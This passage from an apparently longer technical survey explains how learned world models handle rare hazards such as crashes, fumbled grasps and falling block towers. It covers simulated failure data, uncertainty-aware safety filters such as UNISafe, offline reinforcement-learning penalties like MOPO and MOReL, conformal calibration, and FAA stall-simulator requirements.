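At 3 degrees, a grip of 0.9 gives about 3,860 newtons and a grip of 0.7 gives 3,550, an 8% difference that good sensors could detect. At 1 degree the difference is only about 1%, which a bump in the road or a slightly worn tyre could hide. The difference is also useful only if the engineer has chosen the right curve, because a different curve would give a different estimate of the grip from the same measurements.

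### Staging accidents in software

An engineered simulator can produce as many crashes as a developer wants without hurting anyone. It also records the exact steering and braking that led to each crash, which accident videos rarely do, and can replay the same situation with a different action.

*ReSim* (Yang, Chitta and colleagues, 2025) used this approach to train a driving world model. It started with 4 million clips of driving from web videos and 85,000 clips from an expert driving dataset with recorded actions, and added 88,000 clips from CARLA, an engineered driving simulator. About half of the CARLA clips are hazardous. In these, a competent driving program controls the car for one second, and then another program takes over for four. The second program might swerve, force its way into another lane, or disable the brakes and accelerate into the car in front.

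The clearest measurement of the benefit comes from a test on 540 clips of real driving from the Waymo dataset, which the model hadn't trained on. The researchers gave each model the real car's path and asked it to generate the video. A separate network estimated the car's path from that video, and the researchers measured how far the estimate was from the real path. They also ran the test without giving the models a path.

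| Video from | Path error, no path given | Path error, real path given |
|---|---|---|
| Real camera | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Vista | 5.68 | 1.89 |
| ReSim without simulated clips | 1.47 | 1.18 |
| ReSim | 1.13 | 0.86 |

Real video has an error of 0.58 because the network that estimates the path makes mistakes, so a perfect world model would score about the same. The simulated clips removed roughly half of ReSim's error above that level when it received the real path, but they reduced the error by about as much when it received no path. The clips may therefore have improved the model's predictions of ordinary motion more than its response to particular actions. All the recorded driving in this test was by experts, so the result provides little evidence about crashes.

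The researchers had no real video of hazardous actions to compare with, so they asked 15 people to compare videos from Vista, ReSim and a version of ReSim trained without the simulated clips. Each person answered 40 questions, with the models' names hidden. They chose ReSim most often for realism and for following the commanded path. This is a weaker test than comparison with real video, because a viewer can see whether a car turns towards a wall as instructed but can't easily tell whether it would bounce off or crumple. The researchers also report that ReSim sometimes shows a car passing through a parapet, a serious error in a model meant to predict crashes.

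Yang and colleagues also tested whether the simulated clips improved driving decisions. They trained a second network to score videos for collisions and other mistakes, using only footage from CARLA. In 300 difficult real scenes, one of two driving policies proposed a good path and the other a bad one. Using ReSim and the scoring network to choose between the paths gave an average driving score of 74.1 out of 100, compared with 69.7 when ReSim was trained without the simulated clips. Choosing with Vista's own measure of uncertainty gave 59.2, and averaging the two paths gave 66.8. Always choosing the better path would have given 94.2. The simulated clips helped, but most of ReSim's lead over Vista came from other differences.

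None of these tests shows whether CARLA's crashes resemble real ones. An engineered simulator also contains a value for grip, and if its developers set it to 0.9 for a road where the true value is 0.7, a model trained on its skids will learn the wrong limit, however many skids it simulates. The developers could vary the grip between runs so that the training data includes how a car moves at each value. But the learned simulator would then have to infer the grip from recent driving, and at low slip angles a tyre behaves almost identically at 0.7 and 0.9.

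### Simulated fumbles and real ones

Robot grasping provides a more direct test of whether simulated failures help. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Happy Path*, first checked how well five existing world models predict how an object moves when a robot arm touches it. They compared each model with a trivial one that copies the first frame and so predicts that nothing moves. The best model's error was only 10.4% lower than the trivial model's, and two models did worse than the trivial one. Even when the real object was pushed over, the models tended to predict that it would stay close to where it started.

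To correct this, the researchers took successful grasps in an engineered simulator and shifted the gripper, rotated it, or changed when it closed. This gave about 62,000 recordings with 96 objects, and 13,577 of the recordings involved failures. The simulator tracks where every object is at every moment, and the researchers used this in two extra training signals. One gives more weight to the small part of the image where the gripper touches the object. The other trains the model to follow the same points on the object's surface from frame to frame. The researchers call the complete method WorldReforge.

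The table gives the average error in the object's position, in pixels, on separate simulated recordings. The trivial model's error was 9.38.

| World model | Before | After training on simulated grasps | With the extra signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos3 Nano | 9.07 | 6.81 | 6.51 |
| LingBot-VA | 9.60 | 7.12 | 7.12 |
| DreamDojo | 9.57 | 11.81 | 11.62 |

Most of the improvement came from the simulated data, and the extra signals added a little. The total reduction was 28% for Cosmos3 Nano, and 35% for objects the model hadn't seen in this training. But the same data made DreamDojo worse, so developers can't assume simulated failures will help every model.

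Cosmos3 Nano's error also fell less on recordings related to failures (21%) than on the others (37%), so part of the benefit was a better model of ordinary grasps. When the researchers replaced half of the successful grasps in the training set with failed attempts in which the gripper had closed, the error on that kind of failure fell from 12.8 to 10.5 pixels. The error on successful holding rose slightly, from 7.1 to 7.3 pixels.

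The researchers also tested the models on 100 pairs of recordings that began with the same image but continued with different actions. The original Cosmos3 Nano was worse than the trivial model at predicting how the two outcomes would differ. WorldReforge reduced its error by 43%, to well below the trivial model's. This is the best evidence that the model learned something about the effects of actions.

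All these results come from the simulator that produced the training data. To see whether the improvement carried over to reality, Zhao and colleagues recorded 300 failures by a real robot and measured how closely the predicted images matched the real ones, using PSNR, where higher values mean a closer match. Cosmos3 Nano's score rose from 20.80 to 21.48 decibels, or roughly 14% less squared error per pixel.

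That gain doesn't show that the model learned how real objects fall or slip, because PSNR covers the whole image, most of which is the arm and the background. In simulation, DreamDojo's PSNR rose by more than 2 decibels while its error in the object's position grew by 21%. In the comparison of training sets, Cosmos3 Nano reached a PSNR of 21.23 on the real failures after training on simulated successes alone. Replacing half of the successes with different kinds of failure gave between 21.20 and 21.37. Most of the improvement on real failures therefore seems to have come from simulated grasps in general. Tracking the objects in the 300 real videos would be a better test, and the researchers already have a program that does this for generated video.

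Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, try to train a world model without any recorded failures. They alter the actions from successful demonstrations and have the model generate several videos for each altered action. Automatic scorers reward the videos that follow the action and look physically plausible, and further training makes such videos more likely. This could stop a model from showing obviously impossible events, such as a cup that moves before the gripper reaches it. But a loosely held cup might slip or stay put, and a video of either could look plausible. An engineered simulator at least uses its values for friction and weight to calculate which one happens.

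### Stalls in flight simulators

Aviation regulators have dealt with a similar gap in the simulators that train airline pilots. A wing produces more lift as its angle of attack (the angle at which it meets the air) increases, but beyond a certain angle it stalls and loses lift. Pilots need to recognise and recover from a stall, so a training simulator should behave like the real aircraft beyond that angle.

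For years, many simulators may not have done so. According to *FSTD Evaluation and Qualification for Full Stall Training Tasks* (2018), a bulletin from the US Federal Aviation Administration, earlier requirements mostly checked the speed at which the simulated aircraft stalled. They put little emphasis on how it handled past the angle that triggers the stall warning, so a simulator could match the real aircraft's stall speed but get its handling in the stall wrong. As a result, simulators didn't always give pilots the cues they needed to recognise an approaching stall or practise a recovery.

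The FAA had already changed its rules with *Flight Simulation Training Device Qualification Standards* (2016). It concluded that inadequate simulators may have contributed to several accidents, including the 2009 crash of Colgan Air flight 3407. It estimated that upgrading existing simulators for stalls and other new training tasks would cost $72.7 million.

Since March 2019, any simulator that airlines use for full-stall training has needed a model that extends at least 10 degrees beyond the angle of attack that identifies the stall. The model has to include weaker controls, reduced stability and uncommanded rolling where these are typical of the aircraft. It also has to reproduce the apparent randomness of a stall, because the same manoeuvre can turn out differently each time. This requirement is useful for learned simulators too, because one that always predicted the average outcome would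 make a stall look more predictable than it is.

The new rules rely partly on human judgment. A pilot who has experienced stalls in the simulated aircraft, or in one that shares its type rating, must fly the simulator and confirm that it behaves correctly. For older simulators whose flight-test data are incomplete or unsuitable, the FAA may accept such a pilot's assessment in place of some measurements. A pilot can often tell that a simulated wing drops too gently, but can't quantify the force on it. The assessment still depends on experience of the hazard, though only a few people need to have had it.

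Operators also have to identify the data behind the model and state the range of angles for which it is valid. If they lack data for some way of entering a stall, they have to say so. An operator may choose not to model full stalls, but then airlines can use the simulator only for training up to the approach to a stall, and its certificate has to state that limit. Developers of learned simulators could similarly publish the range of speeds, slip angles or contact forces in their training data.

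## Planning while the hazardous region stays unmodeled

A flight simulator without a full stall model is still useful for training, as long as nobody uses it past the approach to a stall. An agent can likewise leave the gap in its learned simulator unfilled, estimate where the gap begins, and plan as though everything beyond that point were dangerous. For example, it can avoid skids without knowing how they unfold if it recognizes that it has no data on them.

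### Penalties for leaving the data

This idea comes from offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns only from a fixed set of recordings. A model trained on the recordings makes mistakes in situations they don't cover, and a policy trained inside the model tends to exploit any mistake that overstates an action's reward. Two groups proposed similar remedies in 2020.

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtract a penalty from the reward:

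$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a)$$

Here $u(s,a)$ is an upper limit on the model's error for that state and action. If the limit is correct and $\lambda$ is large enough, a policy earns at least as much reward in the real world as in the penalised model.

The guarantee requires a very accurate model. For rewards of at most $r_{\max}$, the proof uses $\lambda = \gamma r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. If $r_{\max}$ is 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.99, then $\lambda$ is 99, and an error of 0.01 leads to a penalty of 0.99, almost as large as the maximum reward for a step. Nobody can calculate the true upper limit on the error for an unknown system, so in their experiments Yu and colleagues estimated the error from the model's own predicted variance.

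In *MOReL*, Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020) divide state-action pairs into known and unknown, counting a pair as known only if the model's error there is guaranteed to be small. They modify the model so that any unknown pair leads to HALT, a state where the agent receives a penalty at every step forever. Thomas and colleagues used the same kind of penalty for predicted falls, but *MOReL* applies it wherever data are missing. Some pairs count as unknown even though the model predicts them correctly, because nobody can guarantee that it does.

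The agent pays for this caution when the best policy needs an unknown action. With plenty of data and perfect planning, its loss compared with the best policy is at most

$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{T}\big]$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward per step and $T$ is the step at which the best policy first takes an unknown action. With $R_{\max} = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the limit is 1.3 if that happens after 500 steps. If it happens after 10 steps, the limit is 181, and since no two policies can differ by more than 200, the theorem then promises almost nothing.

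Both methods are still in use. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents them as the standard forms of pessimism about a learned model, and *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) applies MOPO's penalty to real robots. The methods differ in how strictly they confine the agent to situations the data covers. Yu and colleagues note that their penalty lets an agent take a few risky steps and then return to familiar states, whereas HALT ends the attempt. This flexibility helps the agent earn reward, but it is less attractive if a risky step could destroy the robot.

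### A safety filter trained in imagination

Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, apply the idea to a safety filter called UNISafe. They start with a world model trained on camera images, actions and labels that mark visible failures. A classifier $\ell(z)$ takes the model's compressed version of each image, $z$, and gives a positive value for a safe state and a negative one for a failure.

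The filter learns by practising inside the world model. Leaving out discounting, it learns a value

$$V(z) = \min\Big\{\ell(z),\; \max_a V(z')\Big\}$$

where $z'$ is the next state that the model predicts for action $a$. $V(z)$ is the smallest safety margin the robot will have from now on if it always acts as safely as possible. If it is negative, the robot is in an unrecoverable state. When a robot proposes an action, the filter checks $V$ at the predicted next state. If the value is too low, it replaces the action with the one that has the highest value. This is a longer look ahead than simple action filters take, but every step of it relies on the world model.

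A toy car shows how this can fail. The car has to avoid a grey circle and a purple rectangle, but the model's training data never showed it entering the rectangle. When the model simulated the car driving in, it predicted that the car would teleport to a safe place outside. A filter trained on that prediction would learn that driving into the rectangle is safe. Vista made a similar mistake when it predicted that a van would vanish before a collision.

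To detect such predictions, Seo and colleagues train 5 to 10 small networks to predict the next state, each starting from different random parameters. Every network predicts a range of outcomes, and the measure of epistemic uncertainty is

$$u = H(\text{all predictions combined}) - \text{average } H(\text{each prediction})$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of how spread out a prediction is. Suppose the networks are predicting a coin toss. If they all give heads and tails equal chances, the two terms are equal and $u$ is zero, because the uncertainty comes from the coin. If half are certain of heads and half are certain of tails, $u$ is high, because the networks disagree.

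The score depends on the starting state and the action as well as the predicted state. A check on the predicted state alone would miss the error, because the teleported car ends up somewhere familiar.

The developer then needs a threshold $\epsilon$ above which a transition counts as unfamiliar. Seo and colleagues set it with conformal prediction, a method that uses held-back data to limit the rate of false alarms. For a robot that pulls blocks from a stack, they held back 100 runs and found the score that 95% of each run's steps stayed below. They used the 96th smallest of these 100 scores as the threshold. This gives at least a 95% chance that, in a new run from the same source, at least 95% of the steps fall below the threshold.

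The last step combines both kinds of danger in one safety margin:

$$\tilde\ell = \min\big\{\ell(z),\; \kappa\,(\epsilon - u)\big\}$$

with $\kappa$ a positive constant. The margin is negative if the classifier recognises a failure or if the transition is too unfamiliar. The filter learns $V$ from this combined margin, so it turns the robot back before it reaches either one.

Sometimes even the filter's own replacement action is unfamiliar. For this case, Seo and colleagues add a rule that stops the robot and calls for a person. Stopping is usually safe for a robot arm at a table, but a drone can't stop flying, and a car that stops on a motorway creates a new danger.

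### What the toy car showed

In the first test, the car failed if it moved more than 0.6 metres above or below the centre line. The training data were 1,000 runs that never entered the failure region. The researchers knew the car's true dynamics, so they could compare the filter's classifications with the correct ones. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the filter's accuracy on safe states and its accuracy on unsafe states, so random guessing scores 0.5.

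UNISafe scored 0.94 despite being trained on no failures, but the result depended heavily on the threshold. Raising the threshold by 0.3 lowered the score to 0.71, because the filter then classified more than half of the unsafe states as safe. Lowering it by 0.3 reduced the score only to 0.90.

The uncertainty measure also affected the score. Using the largest amount of random noise that any network predicted gave 0.83. According to *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024), this was the only kind of measure that the original MOPO paper tried. Checking only whether the predicted state was familiar gave 0.78, as we would expect from the teleporting car example.

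In a second task, the car had to avoid a circle with a radius of half a metre. The researchers combined 1,000 expert runs that stayed clear of danger with different numbers of random runs, some of which ended in failure. The table compares UNISafe with LatentSafe, an otherwise similar filter that ignores uncertainty.

| Random runs added | Failures as share of data | Balanced accuracy, LatentSafe | Balanced accuracy, UNISafe |
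|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.4% | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| 50 | 1.1% | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 1.9% | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| 500 | 6.7% | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 1,000 | 11.3% | 0.97 | 0.97 |

UNISafe helped most when the data contained no failures. Ten random runs raised its score to 0.93, and more runs brought no further gain until there were 500, at which point LatentSafe did just as well. Developers should therefore still record failures when they can do so safely, and use caution about unfamiliar situations to cover the failures they can't record.

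The researchers also had the filters control the car, using the version with 50 random runs. From 181 difficult starting points, with the car facing the obstacle, UNISafe kept it safe 82% of the time and LatentSafe 63%. From all of the roughly 10,000 safe starting points, the figures were 97% and 98%. UNISafe's benefit was therefore limited to starts close to danger, where a safety filter matters, but these make up a small part of ordinary driving.

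### Pulling blocks from a stack

In the next, harder task, a simulated robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. The world model learned from 3,000 runs that included successes and failures. The table gives results over 1,000 starting positions, all with the same policy proposing the actions.

| Filter | Succeeded | Failed | Unfinished | Actions changed |
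|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| LatentSafe | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Trained only on successes | 71% | 28% | 1% | 14% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe, noise not separated | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

UNISafe halved the failure rate compared with no filter, but it changed more than a third of the robot's actions to do so. The version in the last row also counts disagreement but doesn't separate it from random noise. It had slightly fewer failures, partly because it left more than a quarter of the runs unfinished. A developer who looked only at failures would choose this version, although UNISafe completes far more runs.

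The filter trained only on successes was similar in principle to the one that did so well in the first car test, but it barely improved on LatentSafe. This is probably because the car's position alone showed whether it was in danger, and the safe data ended where the danger began, whereas a pull that topples the stack can start almost exactly like one that works. Networks trained only on good pulls may therefore all predict that the block will come out safely, and the filter has no labelled failures to correct them. The filter changed only 14% of actions, which is consistent with this explanation. However, it was also trained on half as many runs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of missing failures.

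In a version with blocks of varying size, weight and friction, the filter trained on successes changed 51% of actions, and the robot failed 46% of the time. With UNISafe, 40% of actions were changed and the robot failed 22% of the time. Evidently, a filter must not only intervene often but also choose corrections that keep the stack standing, and a model trained without examples of falling stacks provides little information about which corrections will do that.

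Seo and colleagues also tested whether a penalty like MOPO's could keep a policy safe without a filter. They trained a policy on the same recordings and subtracted half the uncertainty score from its reward. The policy failed in 63% of ordinary runs and 95% of harder ones. Adding UNISafe reduced these figures to 26% and 36%, but left many runs unfinished. They tried only one penalty weight, and a heavier one might have done better. The result still supports using a fixed limit where a mistake is irreversible, because a large enough reward can outweigh a penalty.

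### A real Jenga tower

The researchers then had a real robot arm play Jenga, in which a player removes a block from a tower and places it on top. The 720 training runs consisted of 480 successes, 90 failures and 150 random movements that didn't touch the tower. The 90 failures couldn't include every way a tower can fall, so the method had to rely on its uncertainty measure for the rest.

The researchers replayed the robot's actions from 50 runs in which the tower had collapsed, this time letting a filter intervene. The tower fell in 8% of the replays with UNISafe and 82% with LatentSafe, even though the researchers had made LatentSafe more cautious than usual to give it a fair chance. UNISafe changed 19% of the actions.

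This is strong evidence that the filter can prevent real failures. But every replayed run needed stopping, so the test doesn't measure how often the filter intervenes needlessly. A person also controlled the robot with UNISafe switched on and could still tilt and extract blocks, which suggests that the filter wasn't too restrictive. However, the blocks were always in nearly the same arrangement, and the researchers acknowledge that the filter can't reliably protect a tower arranged entirely differently.

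### Where unfamiliarity is a poor guide to danger

UNISafe assumes that unfamiliar actions are dangerous and familiar ones are well predicted. In the first car test, unfamiliar actions were dangerous by design, because only the failure region was missing from the data. In the second test, the car could also leave the mapped area, which was unfamiliar but safe. The filter would have treated this as a failure, so the researchers tracked the car's true position and switched off the penalty outside the area. They could do this because they knew that nothing was out there, but a robot in a new building wouldn't have that information.

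The second half of the assumption can fail too. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that a prediction can be wrong even when the transition resembles the training data. Their networks are also separate from the world model, so they can agree with one another while the world model is wrong.

Conformal prediction doesn't solve either problem, because it uses only familiar data. It limits how often the filter raises an alarm about ordinary transitions, but not how many dangerous ones it misses. If the threshold is 1.0 and every dangerous transition scores 0.9, the filter misses all of them even though the guarantee still holds.

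### Watching for wrong predictions

In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) trained a world model for another toy car on 1,500 runs at normal speed, then added a slippery zone where the car moves 1.5 times as fast. When the car entered the zone, UNISafe's uncertainty score barely changed and stayed below the threshold until the car hit an obstacle. The networks had all learned the same speed from the same data, so they agreed on a wrong prediction.

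At every step, their own filter measures the prediction error, which is the distance between the predicted state and the state the camera shows. It uses recent errors to set a radius $q$ around the next prediction, searches within that radius for the state with the lowest safety value, and bases its decision on that value. When the model predicts well, the radius is small and the filter rarely interferes. In the slippery zone, the errors grew immediately, and the filter steered the car away in time.

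A rule called adaptive conformal inference adjusts the radius. It keeps a running number $\alpha_t$, and a lower $\alpha_t$ means a larger radius:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \lambda\,(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of errors that may exceed the radius, and $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the latest error did and 0 otherwise. Cao and Bansal use $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 0.05$. Each error that exceeds the radius lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.04 and each one that doesn't raises it by 0.01, so $\alpha_t$ stays level on average when one error in five exceeds the radius. They also cap the radius to keep the search from reaching states that make no physical sense.

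An experiment compared four filters in 480 runs on a real robot arm that tips a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. Half the runs replayed failures, to test how many each filter would rescue, and half replayed successes, to test how many it would spoil. Under ordinary conditions, all the filters rescued many failures. When the arm jerked the tomato out of the pan, UNISafe still rescued many, because it detected that the movement was unfamiliar. But when the world model received camera images that were ten steps (two thirds of a second) old, the strongest of the other filters rescued only half as many failures as the new filter. The old images looked normal, so UNISafe had little basis for flagging them.

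The researchers created similar mismatches between model and reality in a simulated task where a robot arm had to move a globe past a vase. UNISafe had the fewest failures, but it classified so many states as unfamiliar that the robot often stalled. The new filter had more failures than UNISafe but completed the task most often. Which filter is better depends on how much worse a broken vase is than an unfinished task.

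Cao and Bansal prove a guarantee for their method, but it is weak over short periods. With the settings for the real robot, it guarantees at least a 75% chance that no more than 62% of prediction errors in a 100-step run exceed the radius. It also covers only prediction errors, not accidents.

More fundamentally, the filter can react only after a prediction has gone wrong. A car that drives onto ice at 20 metres per second and can brake at only 1 metre per second squared needs 200 metres to stop, compared with 25 on a dry road. The filter may detect the error within the first tenth of a second, but if a wall is 100 metres ahead, the car is already in an unrecoverable state.

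The search for a bad outcome also works only if the model can represent one. In the vase task, the researchers converted the worst state within the radius back into a picture, which showed the vase falling over. The model could represent a falling vase because 1,286 of its 3,000 training runs had ended in failure. If a cautious agent had collected the training runs, the same search might find only upright vases, however large the radius.

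### Counting needless refusals

A filter that blocks every action never causes an accident, so developers need to measure how many safe actions a filter blocks. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) trace many of these errors to the way the model compresses its camera images. If the model encodes a safe situation and a dangerous one as the same list of numbers, no filter that relies on those numbers can tell them apart.

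To measure this, the researchers group recorded transitions into cells of similar states and actions. Suppose a cell contains nine safe transitions and one dangerous one. A filter that must treat the whole cell the same way can reject the dangerous transition only by rejecting all ten. They define the overlap as the share of all safe transitions that are in a cell with at least one dangerous transition. They prove by counting that any filter that makes one decision per cell must reject at least this share of safe transitions to reject every recorded dangerous one.

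The test uses a ball in a maze with a block in a random position. The block is visible to the camera but can't be inferred from the ball's position and speed. The test compares three ways of using safety labels, with each filter calibrated to accept about 2% of dangerous actions. These filters can give different outputs within a cell, so they don't have to refuse as many actions as the overlap suggests.

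| Where the safety labels are used | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Dangers from the block accepted | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier added to a finished world model | 96–97% | 30% | 15% | 39% |
| Training of the world model itself | 94–96% | 32% | 12% | 32% |
| Separate network that reads the same images | 44–46% | 16% | 3% | 72% |

Without a filter, the ball also reached 72% of the goals, but 37% of runs ended with it hitting a wall and 11% with it hitting the block. With the separate network, these collision rates fell to 6% and 1%. A filter can therefore prevent most accidents with little loss in task performance if it keeps the information that matters for safety. The ordinary world model retained almost no information about the block. When the researchers moved only the block, the decisions of the filter built on that model never changed.

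The fourth column shows a weakness in the 2% limit. The limit applies to an average over all dangers, so a filter can meet it by detecting nearly every wall while still accepting 15% of the actions that would hit the block. Similarly, the average training loss can be low even when the model predicts rare accidents badly.

A stricter limit also leads to more refusals of safe actions. The filter on the finished world model refused 4% of safe actions when it accepted 20% of dangerous ones, and 67% when it accepted 0.2%. With the separate network, the corresponding refusal rates were 4% and 28%.

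Unlike UNISafe's calibration, this one limits missed dangers, so it has to use recorded dangers. To limit misses to a share $\delta$, a developer needs at least $1/\delta - 1$ recorded dangers, which is 49 for 2% and 999 for 0.1%. Mootz and colleagues had 598 because their ball moved at random and often hit things. A developer whose agent has always been careful has the largest data gap but no recorded dangers, so they can't get this more useful guarantee.

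The results come from one maze and one world model. The researchers also calibrated the filters on random actions, which differ from the actions a planner proposes. They suggest extending the guarantee to planned actions in future work.

### The data that a filter keeps out

Each time the filter needlessly blocks an action, it also keeps a transition out of the world model's training data. Retraining then adds no new data from beyond the threshold, so the networks' predictions may keep disagreeing there and the filter may keep blocking actions. This resembles the equilibrium between zone and model that Yang and colleagues describe, except that nothing ensures that the permitted region is as large as the data could justify.

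Recalibrating the filter on its own log could even shrink that region. Suppose uncertainty scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the developer sets the threshold at the 95th percentile, 0.95. The next log contains only scores below 0.95, so the same procedure gives a threshold of about 0.90. If nothing else changes, the threshold falls to 0.60 after ten rounds, and the filter blocks 40% of the original actions even though the logs contain no accidents. The developer can avoid this by calibrating on runs that the filter didn't censor.

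Seo and colleagues suggest also using the uncertainty score as a reward when the aim is to improve the model, so that the robot seeks out the transitions that the filter would normally block. The score is then a penalty during ordinary work and a reward during exploration, and someone has to decide which applies. The filter's list of refused actions would be a good place to start exploring, because it shows which missing data are interfering with the task.

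In Cao and Bansal's approach, accurate predictions are one kind of evidence for relaxing a filter. The robot can enter unfamiliar states and continue for as long as its predictions remain accurate. This evidence is easy to collect and available at every step, but accurate predictions while approaching a cliff don't show that the model can predict the fall.

If a failure would do little harm, developers can get better evidence about a particular kind of refused action by running supervised trials. If the action has a 1% chance of causing a failure, the chance of 299 successes in a row is just under 5%. A developer who sees 299 successes in a row can be reasonably confident that the risk is below 1%, at least under the conditions of the trials. With a robot arm and some wooden blocks, 299 trials of 30 seconds each would take about two and a half hours. Showing that the risk is below 1 in 10,000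 would take about 30,000 successes in a row.

If an action could destroy the machine or injure someone, the developer can't wait for the results of such trials before deciding whether it is safe enough to try. The decision to relax the filter must then rest on indirect evidence, such as known physics, milder tests or past accidents involving other machines.
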